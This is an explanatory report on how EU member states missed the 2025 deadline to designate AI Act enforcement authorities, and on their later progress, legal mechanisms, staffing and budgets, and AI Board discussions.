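# Member states' readiness to enforce the EU AI Act and the missed deadline for naming national authorities

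## What member states had to do by 2 August 2025

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages that run to 2028. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or is part of a regulated product. Companies that offer chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI. Most other software falls outside the rules. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many tasks and that other companies build into their products.

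The Act leaves most of its enforcement to the 27 member states, each of which had to name national authorities by 2 August 2025. Most missed that date, and in mid-2026 many still had no authority with legal powers. Some observers therefore expect under-enforcement, meaning that authorities will investigate and punish breaches so rarely or slowly that the rules lose much of their effect. The states had several separate obligations, and how far the delays support that expectation depends partly on what those obligations were.

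### Who enforces what

Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for members of the European Parliament, calls the arrangement a hybrid. National authorities supervise AI systems, the finished tools that take in data and produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office. If a small Belgian firm uses a large American developer's language model to build and sell software that ranks job applicants, the AI Office oversees the model, while the Belgian authority oversees the ranking software and the Belgian employers who use it. Marcelin adds that researchers see the national part as dominant, with a risk of uneven enforcement across the EU.

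The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, changed how supervision is divided between the EU and member states. It gives the AI Office exclusive competence over a system when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model underneath. This rule has exceptions, mainly for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and for certain systems that police forces, border agencies or financial institutions provide. The AI Office also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. An unrelated business that only uses one of these systems stays under national supervision. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU bodies, supervises the EU's own institutions.

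The AI Office now largely supervises the best-known chatbots, while national authorities still have the large job of supervising smaller vendors and most of the employers, hospitals and public bodies that use AI. When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission wrote in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement would also depend on member states properly designating and resourcing their authorities.

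### The authorities, and what they would do about a hiring system

The Act provides for two kinds of national competent authority. One, the market surveillance authority, deals with systems already on the market. Its name comes from product safety law. gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024) reproduces its definition as the authority that acts under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists powers including remote monitoring and access to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. The authority can demand corrections and impose penalties, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to it.

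Some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from an outside organisation before they can be sold. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that issue these certificates, but does not examine AI systems itself. An organisation becomes a "notified body" once the authority has approved it and told the Commission and the other member states.

Each state must also pick one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states. The original Act mentions this role four times but doesn't define its tasks, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), a study of national plans. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the role on its *Single Point of Contact* page as a central contact for the AI Office and the authorities of the other member states.

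The hiring software from the Belgian example shows how the roles divide. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. Suppose the software marks down applicants over fifty, and the vendor never did the bias checks that the high-risk rules require. A rejected applicant who does not know where to complain can write to the single point of contact. The market surveillance authority investigates by asking for the documentation and the training data. It orders the vendor to repair the software or withdraw it, and can seek a fine.

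The notifying authority would normally do nothing, because biometric systems are the only listed high-risk use that currently involves outside certifiers, according to the Omnibus. If the vendor also sold a certified biometric product that proved faulty, the notifying authority would look into the certifier.

If the large developer sold the hiring software itself, the Belgian authority could act against it only by sending a reasoned request to the AI Office through the single point of contact. The AI Office has four months to say whether it will act. A state without a functioning single point of contact therefore has no official way to pass on such a case.

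### What Articles 70 and 99 require

Article 70 requires each member state to establish or designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. One body may do both jobs. The authorities must act independently, impartially and without bias, and their members must refrain from anything incompatible with their duties. The European Commission's *Article 70* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026, and the Omnibus left these requirements unchanged.

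States may otherwise appoint any kind of public entity, according to the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 153* page. In April 2026 the Commission listed Italy's cybersecurity agency, Latvia's consumer protection centre and Ireland's enterprise minister as single points of contact. It is unclear whether a serving minister can be independent in the sense of Article 70, which does not define the word. Pinto notes, however, that for some sensitive uses, including certain systems in law enforcement, migration and the courts, the state must choose a data protection authority or another body designated under the same conditions.

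After choosing its authorities, the state must tell the Commission who they are and what each one does, and report later changes. It must also tell the Commission which authority is the single point of contact, and publish electronic contact details. The only date in Article 70(2), 2 August 2025, applies to the contact details. The duty to designate authorities binds from the same day because the whole chapter on governance began to apply then. The Commission treats the date as the deadline for all these duties. The day before, it reminded states in *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025) that they had to "designate and empower" their authorities by 2 August.

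Article 70(3) requires each state to give its authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources and suitable infrastructure, in addition to naming them and providing their contact details. The authorities need enough permanently available staff who understand AI in depth and know how data is handled and computed. The staff's expertise must also cover privacy law, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and existing standards and laws.

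A telecoms regulator or a consumer agency is unlikely to have all of that in-house. States must reassess these needs every year, and a first report to the Commission on money and staff was also due on 2 August 2025. The article sets no minimum headcount or budget, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether resources are "adequate".

*Article 99*, as amended and published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires each state to lay down rules on penalties and other enforcement measures, and to notify the Commission of them by the date the duty starts to apply. The penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but the Act sets only the maximum fines. These are €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or incomplete information. The higher figure applies,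 except for small and medium-sized firms, which face the lower one. Each state decides how far authorities may fine public bodies, which matters because the Act covers policing and welfare.

### Why a directly applicable law still needs a national one

An EU regulation, unlike a directive, takes effect without national legislation. The Act's closing words, in activeMind.legal's *Article 113*, make it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A company must therefore meet its obligations under the Act whether or not its government has passed any legislation. But the Act also gives governments duties of their own, as *Minister Calleary announces key milestone in the implementation of the EU regulation*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, pointed out in 2024. One of these duties is to enforce the Act at national level.

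If an official asks the hiring vendor for its training data, the vendor's lawyer will want to know which law makes the official's agency the competent authority. The AI Act does not name the agency, and Article 70 requires each state to choose one. The 2019 product-checking regulation lists powers to enter, search and copy, but an agency ordinarily needs national law to confer them on it. Article 99 sets a maximum fine and some factors to weigh, and leaves the procedure to each state. In some countries only a court can impose the fine.

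Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, sent the member states a letter signed on 25 June 2025, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. He wrote that they had to appoint authorities, "where necessary" empower them, and set penalties. An existing regulator with broad powers may need little new law, and any new powers need not come from an act of parliament. Pinto found that states generally use a law that adapts national rules to the EU's, but that some use other kinds of legal act. Counting only statutes can therefore understate how many authorities have powers.

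Reports on the deadline often merge four stages that a state can reach at different times:

- **Announced.** The government has made its choice public. In January 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single point of contact* page already described the role's tasks, but with the proviso that the government or the legislature might decide otherwise.
- **Proposed in a bill.** Luxembourg sent its bill to parliament months before the deadline, according to Pinto, and parliament was still examining it on 2 August 2025.
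- **Legally designated.** The state has adopted the act that names the authority and gives it powers. Italy adopted its implementing law in the weeks after the deadline.
- **Notified to the Commission.** The state has told Brussels which body it has chosen.

A state can notify the Commission of its authorities before it adopts an implementing law. Pinto reports that Cyprus was among the first states to notify, although no implementing law was public. Viola's letter allowed a state without an adopted act to send an account of the steps taken, the steps remaining and the expected date. In April 2026 the European Commission marked the entries for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain on its list of authorities with an asterisk, to show that the national decision still awaited final adoption. A listed body may therefore be able to correspond with the Commission but still lack the power to open an investigation.

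### The timetable as amended

The deadline for authorities falls within a longer schedule, part of which the Omnibus pushed back.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Governance, penalties, rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies, and duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most remaining provisions; the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
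| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Companies had to obey the Act's prohibitions for six months before its penalty rules applied. The chapter on market surveillance did not apply until August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. A state that named its authorities on time would have had a year to hire and train people before most of the work began.

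The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but it did not change the August 2025 deadline. As reasons for the postponement, the European Parliament and Council cited the late arrival of technical standards and other guidance, and the delay in setting up national authorities.

Secondary sources disagree about when the EU adopted the Omnibus. The text is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 24 July. The signed version records the European Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026, which cannot be right because the vote and the decision both came later.

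### The earlier deadline for fundamental rights bodies

The deadline for naming competent authorities is easy to confuse with an earlier one. Article 77(2) of the Act (European Commission, *Article 77*) required each state to publish, by 2 November 2024, a list of the public bodies that already protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Ireland listed nine, including its Data Protection Commission and its Ombudsman for Children. Ireland's Department of Enterprise stressed that these bodies would not become competent authorities or take on tasks under the Act. They would gain extra powers to help with their existing work, chiefly access to documents about high-risk systems. Kroet (2025) reported in May 2025, in *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act*, that Italy and Hungary had still not complied.

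Since the Omnibus, a fundamental rights body that wants documents under the AI Act has to ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. Where a state has no such authority, an equality body looking into the hiring software has no one to ask under the Act and must rely on any powers it has under other laws.

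## How many states met the deadline, and why others did not

Only Denmark and Lithuania had legally designated their authorities by 2 August 2025, according to Shadée Pinto's country-by-country study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (October 2025). About nine states had done so by June 2026, and Germany followed at the end of July. These figures are approximate because compilers use different tests of designation and depend on what governments choose to publish.

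### The count at the deadline

As of 23 July 2025, ten days before the deadline, thirteen member states had not publicly announced any authority: France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Austria, Sweden, Estonia, Portugal, Malta, Greece, Croatia, Hungary, Slovakia and Romania. Pinto found this by searching government and parliamentary websites, press articles and legal blogs between February and July.

States were further behind on legislation, and only Denmark and Lithuania passed an implementing law in time. Finland, Italy, Luxembourg and Romania had bills in parliament that did not pass by the deadline, and the other 21 governments had not yet submitted a bill. Thirteen of those 21 had a draft or were reportedly writing one, and Pinto found no sign of a draft in the other eight.

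Some of these classifications overstate states' progress. Romania's bill concerned AI but did not name authorities or otherwise implement the Act, so Romania was no further along than the 21. Pinto also counts 14 states as having a known plan, but two of those plans lacked government backing. Bulgaria's came from a minor party, and Germany's was an unofficial working document that predated a change of government. If those two are excluded, 15 governments had not announced a choice.

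Other classifications may be too harsh, as Pinto partly acknowledges. The study could not account for unpublished decisions or confidential talks between ministries. It relied on machine translation for many documents, and Pinto admits to not fully understanding 27 legislative procedures. Pinto lists Malta among the 13 states without an announcement, although two Maltese regulators had already described their new roles on their websites. Cyprus is listed among the eight with no sign of a draft, although it had already notified the Commission. If Cyprus had also adopted a legal act without publishing it, three states met the deadline.

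The figure of 21 needs the most care, because a state can sometimes designate its authorities without a bill. Ireland and Hungary, both among the 21, later did so, Ireland through a statutory instrument and Hungary through a government decree.

Such corrections would change the totals by a few states but not the general picture. A Commission official likewise told Kroet in August 2025 that some states had sent notifications, which the Commission was examining, but that most appeared to have missed the deadline (*German government urged to start proper supervision of AI*). *Only a few countries have designated AI Act enforcement authorities* (Cullen International, September 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on a survey of 18 EU countries.

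### Two counts from 2026

The European Commission publishes a list of member states' single points of contact. Marcelin counted eight of the 27 states on it in March 2026. The list still had eight in mid-April, but the entries for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were pending. The other five were Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, keeps a different tally. It rates a state "clear" if the state has designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, "partial clarity" if it has a pending bill, has made an announcement or has designated only one of the two, and "unclear" if it has designated neither. On 17 June 2026 it rated nine states clear, twelve partial and six unclear.

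| Member states | Commission's list, April 2026 | Future of Life Institute, 17 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania | Listed | Clear |
| Slovenia | Listed, decision pending | Clear |
| Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Malta | Not listed | Clear |
| Latvia | Listed | Partial |
| Luxembourg, Spain | Listed, decision pending | Partial |
| Czech Republic, France, Germany, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden | Not listed | Partial |
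| Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece | Not listed | Unclear |

Most of the increase from two states to nine in ten months came early. Italy's law took effect in October 2025, Slovenia's in November and Finland's on 1 January 2026, and the Irish and Hungarian measures also date from 2025. The Institute gives no dates for Cyprus and Malta. None of the other seven acted after 1 January, so the "clear" group may not have grown between then and mid-2026, though several bills advanced in that time.

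### Why the two counts differ

Only five states both appear on the Commission's list and have a "clear" rating, partly because the Commission lists one body per state while the Institute looks for two kinds of authority. Spain, for example, set up a dedicated AI supervision agency in 2023, and the Institute accepts it as Spain's market surveillance authority and single point of contact. But the notifying authority exists only as a proposal in a draft law, so Spain gets a "partial" rating.

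The Commission and the Institute also use different evidence. States notify the Commission, which examines the notifications before publishing a name. The Institute works from national laws, bills and announcements, and invites readers to send corrections. Luxembourg could therefore appear on the Commission's list based on a choice that its parliament had not yet approved.

Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta are the reverse case. The two-month gap between the counts cannot explain why Denmark and Finland were missing in April, because the Danish law had been in force since 2 August 2025 and the Finnish one since January. Either these states were slow to notify the Commission or the Commission was slow to process what they sent. Either way, a blank on the list is weak evidence that a state has no authority.

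The entries for Latvia and Slovenia are harder to reconcile. The Commission listed Latvia's consumer protection centre without marking its designation as unfinished, but the Institute found only a ministry report recommending the centre for the role. Latvia may have taken a formal decision that the Institute missed, or the Commission may not mark every unfinished designation. The Commission was more cautious than the Institute about Slovenia, and still described the decision as pending five months after the Slovenian law took effect. It may not have updated the entry.

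The Institute's ratings are sometimes inconsistent. Its "partial" group includes both Poland, where a bill had passed one chamber of parliament, and Portugal, where a junior minister had announced one authority and nobody had named the other. Belgium is rated "unclear", although its coalition agreement also names a likely main regulator. Pliauškaitė's *EU AI Act Regulatory Directory* separates these cases better by distinguishing authorities that a state has officially designated from those it has only identified in a bill or other formal communication. The Institute also describes Italy as the first state to pass an implementing law, although its entry for Denmark shows a law in force two months before Italy's.

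The "clear" ratings are still the better guide to how many states have legally designated authorities, particularly where the Institute cites the legal act. By this measure, Germany's law would have brought the total to ten at the end of July 2026 if nothing else had changed. Denmark's case is a reason not to read too much into a rating. The country had still not named its national supervisor on 6 August, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T.

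Even a perfect count would establish only the legal position on a given date, not whether an authority could investigate a company. In autumn 2025 Spain was already guiding twelve providers of high-risk systems through its regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing scheme, according to a survey of seven countries by the law firm DLA Piper. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had begun training staff to test AI systems before Germany had designated any authority, Kroet reported. Italy counts as "clear", but its law gave the government a further year to issue decrees aligning national legislation with the Act. Ireland also counts as "clear", but its central AI office did not yet exist in June 2026.

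### Why states were late

Pinto attributes the delays to disputes over which body should have which powers, slow legislation and national politics, and gives one example of each. These causes are plausible but untested, because Pinto does not check whether Denmark and Lithuania faced fewer of these difficulties than the late states. More than one cause can also apply to the same state, as seems to have happened in Germany.

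Pinto cites France as an example of disputes over powers. The government reportedly spent months deciding how to divide the work among existing regulators. The evidence is a single report in Contexte, a French political news service. According to the report's headline, the trouble arose from AI in democratic processes and in critical infrastructure.

France published its plan only after Pinto's cut-off date, and the plan gives an idea of how much work had to be divided among authorities. According to DLA Piper, the data protection authority would police emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the medicines agency would supervise high-risk medical devices. The directorate for competition and consumer protection would coordinate the rest and serve as the single point of contact.

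The regulators had agreed on a plan, but it needed a law to take effect. In June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still listed only a legislative proposal for France.

The Netherlands also chose to spread supervision across sectors, but moved more slowly. In autumn 2025 the government expected its data protection authority and its digital infrastructure inspectorate to share the coordinating role, but it had formally appointed neither. It published draft legislation in April 2026, with the inspectorate as single point of contact. Finland and Ireland also chose decentralised models, and both had legal designations in force by January 2026. The model alone therefore does not explain the Dutch delay, although it leaves ministries with many boundaries to settle.

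**Slow legislation.** Luxembourg's government introduced a bill in December 2024, eight months before the deadline, that would make the data protection commission the main market surveillance authority. The Institute still described the text as a draft in June 2026, a year and a half later. Finland's bill was also before parliament at the deadline and became law within five months.

Pinto does not say what held up the Luxembourg bill, so "slow legislation" describes the delay more than it explains it. The choice of legal instrument probably affects how quickly a state can act. Ireland and Hungary could act faster because ministers designated the authorities themselves, but that may not be possible in every state, particularly where an authority needs new powers to search premises or impose fines. Even Ireland had to go to parliament for its central AI office.

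Poland set itself a larger task because its bill creates a new body, the Commission on the Development and Safety of AI, to act as market surveillance authority. A draft existed in July 2025, but the lower house did not adopt the bill until 11 June 2026, and on 17 June it was awaiting the upper house. After the law passes, the new body will also have to recruit staff and organise itself, a delay that Pinto expects existing regulators to avoid.

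Pinto's example of political disruption is Germany, where an early election left the country with a government that could do little beyond routine business. The election took place on 23 February 2025, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025), not in March as the study states. The mistake may come from the date of the final result, which officials established on 14 March.

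The election can explain a slow start, but it does not explain the later delays well. The digital ministry's draft is dated 11 September 2025, more than six months after the vote and almost six weeks after the deadline. DLA Piper reported at the time that the ministry wanted to move quickly and had consulted the federal states and industry associations. Even so, the cabinet took another five months to adopt a bill.

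That second delay may have had other causes. Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar, suggested at a Science Media Center briefing that the government might be reconsidering parts of the draft that could breach EU law, though he called this pure speculation. The draft had also reopened the question of who should supervise. It gave the role to the Bundesnetzagentur instead of the data protection authorities, which publicly criticised the choice as a serious weakening of fundamental rights. This dispute looks much like the French problem, although nobody has shown that it delayed the cabinet.

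The German cabinet adopted the bill on 10 February 2026, according to KI Bundesverband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), a briefing from an AI industry association. Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), a press release from another trade body, gives the date as 11 February. On 13 February the government sent the bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, as especially urgent. It reached the Bundestag, the elected chamber, on 9 March. The explanatory text of the bill, the Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), still gave 2 August 2025 as the deadline for member states to complete such legislation.

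The Bundestag first debated the bill on 20 March. On 10 June its digital committee recommended an amended version. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted in favour, the far-right AfD and the Greens voted against, and the Left abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). On 12 June, ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported that the law had passed. The Bundesrat had cleared it by 10 July, according to a statement from the TÜV testing association in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026).

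The German law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year late and four days before most of the Act began to apply. That day, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it had become Germany's market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints office. The law took effect less than six months after the cabinet decision, but that decision came nearly twelve months after the election. Most of Germany's delay therefore arose inside government, before parliament had a bill to vote on.

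A single date also does not fully describe Germany's designation, because supervision is divided among several authorities. Existing regulators keep their own sectors, such as the financial supervisor BaFin for AI in banking and insurance. The bill left supervision of AI systems used by the sixteen federal states' public bodies to authorities chosen under each state's law, and the committee did not change that clause. A state may choose to assign this supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur. A parent who wants to complain about grading software in a state school can write to the Bundesnetzagentur's complaints office, which may then have to find out which state authority is responsible. The committee added a requirement that the federal government review how the arrangement is working within eighteen months.

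## Staff, budgets and discussions in the AI Board

Even with full legal powers, an authority needs money and staff who can examine AI systems. Article 70(6) of the AI Act therefore requires each member state to report to the Commission on its authorities' finances and staff and assess whether they are adequate. Reports are due every two years, the first by 2 August 2025 and the second in August 2027. The Commission passes them to the AI Board, which has one representative per state, for discussion and possible recommendations.

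Each state therefore assesses itself, and the other states then discuss that assessment. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024), every state has one vote, and a simple majority can adopt a recommendation if the members do not reach consensus. Fourteen states could in principle criticise the other thirteen, but they may be reluctant to because many would be open to the same criticism. The Board also has only an advisory role.

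### What the Commission asked states to report

Roberto Viola's letter of 25 June 2025 reminded states of the report less than six weeks before it was due. An annex listed what they should send, mostly about the legal position of the authorities. Each state was to name the legal act that designated them and cite the national provisions that gave its market surveillance authorities their powers under the 2019 product-checking regulation, and any extra powers under the AI Act. By default, the existing regulator of a product or a bank also supervises its AI. A state that had chosen differently had to justify the choice and explain how the authorities would coordinate.

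Viola asked states with unfinished laws for a timetable and for anything foreseeable in their legislative, administrative or political situation that might affect the date of adoption. Candid answers would explain the delays better than Pinto could from public documents.

Viola's request about resources, by contrast, was a single sentence asking for a report on the authorities' financial and human resources, "with an assessment of their adequacy". The annex does not define a full-time post, and states were not asked to separate AI specialists from other staff, so one government could send a table of posts while another sent a paragraph of assurances. The question for notifying authorities was more precise. They had to show that they had enough competent staff, with expertise in information technology, AI and law.

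Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready for AI Act*, published by the regulatory news service MLex, that the Commission had given states a detailed template for assessing their authorities. That description fits the annex's legal questions better than its request about resources, unless the Commission also sent a separate form.

The European Commission's web page on the AI Board does not include any of the resulting reports, a Board recommendation on resources, or an EU-wide staffing survey. In December 2026 the page listed six documents that the Board had endorsed, none of them about the staff or budgets of national authorities. The two titled "adequacy assessment" assess voluntary codes of practice for AI companies.

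States may still have sent their reports, and the Board may have discussed them in private. Under the Board's rules, members must keep information from meetings confidential, and the AI Office may redact minutes before publishing them. People can request Board documents under the EU's public access law, but for now the usable figures come from national documents.

### Posts and budgets in Germany and Spain

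Germany has published the most detailed plans. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses (8. Ausschuss) gemäß § 96 der Geschäftsordnung* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026) sets out for the Bundestag's budget committee the expected cost of the implementing law. In Spain, *Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial* (AESIA, 2026), a decision by the director of the country's AI supervision agency, gives recruitment results. *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2026), a finance ministry press release, includes some of the agency's spending plans.

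| Body | Figure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur (Germany) | 45 posts: 35.2 specialist, 9.8 support | June 2026 | Planned |
| Federal cybersecurity office (Germany) | 13 posts | June 2026 | Planned |
| Technology office for the security services (Germany) | 8 posts | June 2026 | Planned |
| Occupational safety institute (Germany) | 5 posts | June 2026 | Planned |
| All levels of German government | About €49.4 million a year | June 2026 | Estimated |
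| AESIA (Spain) | 19 permanent posts | March 2025 | Advertised |
| AESIA (Spain) | 15 of those 19 posts | July 2026 | Awarded, contracts to follow |
| AESIA (Spain) | €1.1 million for 2026, €3.0 million for 2027 and €2.7 million for 2028, for agreements and services | August 2026 | Planned |

The government's March bill gave the Bundesnetzagentur 43 posts. Parliament's digital committee then added several tasks, including a register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, and Schäfer and colleagues allowed two more posts for this work. The posts would cost about €6.6 million a year with overheads. The agency would need another €6.5 million a year, mainly to run IT systems, a regulatory sandbox and a link to the EU's database.

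The law, in force since July 2026, does not guarantee the posts. Ministries are supposed to find the extra staff and money within their own parts of the federal budget, and the details depend on budget negotiations over the coming years. A ministry short of money could fill the posts late or move people from other work to fill them. The government also plans to evaluate the law and may adjust the numbers afterwards.

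The federal posts are the smaller part of what Germany expects to need, since about €33.1 million of the yearly €49.4 million would fall on the federal states and their municipalities. Schäfer and colleagues do not say how many people that money would pay for, or give a figure for the financial supervisor BaFin, which has its own funding rules.

The Spanish figures are more useful for showing how long hiring can take. AESIA took fifteen months from advertising the 19 posts to awarding 15 of them, and the successful candidates still had to submit documents before signing contracts. Of the 15 posts, eight are general graduate posts, five have AI in the job title (three of these are for IT specialists), and two are in communications and institutional relations.

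This was a single recruitment round, so it does not show how many people the agency employs. Spain founded AESIA in 2023, before most states had chosen an authority. A body that started the same recruitment process in September 2026 and took as long would award its posts in December 2027, when the rules on hiring software begin to apply.

AESIA plans to spend about €6.7 million on agreements and services over three years, including roughly €2 million for university chairs in AI, €2.3 million for administrative support and €1.5 million for setting up and running a sandbox. None of this is for salaries, so it gives little indication of the agency's total budget and is not meaningfully comparable with the German figures, which include staff.

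Late designation cannot be the only reason for a shortage of capacity. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gets its role from the AI Act itself, so it never had to wait for a national law. In March 2026, nineteen months after the Act entered into force, Wiewiórowski (2026) said in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to members of the European Parliament, that the office had set up a separate AI Act unit by moving officers from other teams and recruiting new ones. It was also running a pilot sandbox, partly to find out whether it had the technical and human capacity for a full one.

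### How the number of authorities affects capacity

States also differ in how many authorities have to share the available specialists. In the 14 national plans that Pinto examined in July 2025, the number of market surveillance authorities ranged from 1 to 13. Most of these states planned only one notifying authority, and none planned more than four. France later announced 17 market surveillance authorities, several of which would share tasks. According to Kroet, in *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*, Ireland designated about 15 authorities in 2025. Its government said the country was among the few that were fully ready, although the central AI office was still to come.

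*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a later mapping written for the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre, covers the 27 member states as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It classes 67% of the 30 jurisdictions as distributing supervision among sector regulators and 27% as concentrating it in one main body. The remaining two had not settled on a model.

Some of these classifications are doubtful. Cabas Arráiz counts Germany as centralised, although its law divides supervision among several authorities. He also counts the Netherlands as centralised around the data protection authority, although the Dutch draft law makes a different body the single point of contact. Reclassifying both countries as distributed would raise that group from 20 to 22 jurisdictions, or 73%. The mapping's total of 41 market surveillance authorities also looks low, given that France alone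 has announced 17. These corrections would strengthen the finding that most states divide the work among several authorities.

The argument for dividing oversight among sector regulators is that they already know the products and the companies. A medicines agency that checks a scanner is well placed to check the AI inside it, and the manufacturer already knows whom to contact. In *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, Pinto sees an advantage in new bodies too, since they can organise themselves around the AI Act from the start.

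Dividing the work among specialised authorities has a drawback, because Article 70(3) requires each one, however small its share, to have staff who understand AI. Only one of the five posts planned for Germany's occupational safety institute is in the senior grade of the civil service.

Authorities can reduce this problem by sharing expertise. The German law sets up a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, and parliament's digital committee strengthened the centre's role so that it can offer other authorities training and advice on testing. The digital committee also created a joint committee of the federal government and the states. At EU level, national authorities can ask for help from the Scientific Panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts that the Commission selects.

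Making sure that everyone knows who is responsible is harder. In April 2026 DIHK (2026), the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, complained that the government's bill was already causing confusion, because one clause could be misread as requiring the bodies that license and register insurance brokers to supervise those brokers' AI as well. DIHK is a business lobby with an interest in simpler supervision, but the problem seems to have been real, since two months later the digital committee gave the Bundesnetzagentur responsibility for AI used by commercial insurance and investment brokers and added rules to help people find the right authority.

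Some divisions of responsibility could affect whether an authority acts at all. Under the Bundesregierung's March bill, the Bundesnetzagentur would need the finance ministry's agreement to use its enforcement powers against a federal tax authority that it suspects of using AI unlawfully in tax matters. The Bundesnetzagentur could set a deadline, and if the two did not agree by then, the case would pass to the ministry. The ministry would then be supervising an authority within its own area of government, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement of independence.

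In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that differences in structure and approach between countries, together with limited capacity, risked inconsistent enforcement. Officials saw the single points of contact and stronger EU-level coordination as the main remedies, but acknowledged that there was no quick solution. A company that sells the same software in both countries could deal with a sector regulator in Ireland and AESIA in Spain, and the two may interpret the same rule differently.

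### What the AI Board has discussed

On 24 March 2025, more than four months before the deadline, AI Board members mentioned "resource issues and challenges in finding technical expertise", according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). Several also wanted guidance on notifying authorities, and members called for a more coordinated approach to penalties. The Commission presented a survey of the states' tentative plans for national governance, and the AI Office was to send Board members a summary.

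The minutes do not record which states were short of staff, or how many. At the same meeting, the Board agreed that members who wanted their position in the minutes would have to say so when they spoke. A government can therefore describe a serious shortage to its peers without the public finding out. This may make the discussion franker, but it also makes it less useful as evidence.

The late designations soon affected the Board's own work. In the European Commission's *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (28 July 2025), the AI Office asked states to nominate members for two permanent sub-groups, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities. The Board's rules reserve the seats for representatives of designated authorities, but states that had not finished designating theirs could provisionally nominate people from the bodies they expected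 to choose. This allowed future regulators to start exchanging experience before they had any powers.

Officials would normally settle differences over how to read the rules in the market surveillance sub-group. The AI Office asked each state for one technical-level representative and a substitute from its single point of contact. In a country like France, one authority would have to speak for all 17 authorities and report the results back to the others. The EDPS is also a full member of the sub-group, as Wiewiórowski told the parliamentarians.

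Public accounts of the 2026 meetings give less detail than the March 2025 minutes. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), about the 20 March meeting, covers national sandboxes and the Digital Omnibus negotiations but does not mention authorities' resources. On 11 June, members discussed progress in setting up market surveillance authorities, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*.

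By the next meeting, on 17 September, most of the AI Act had begun to apply. The Board discussed cooperation on market surveillance and the bodies involved in certifying AI systems before sale, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026), an Italian news report. It also considered a programme for market surveillance authorities to lend staff to the EDPS. The officials might gain useful experience, but their own authorities would have fewer people in the meantime.

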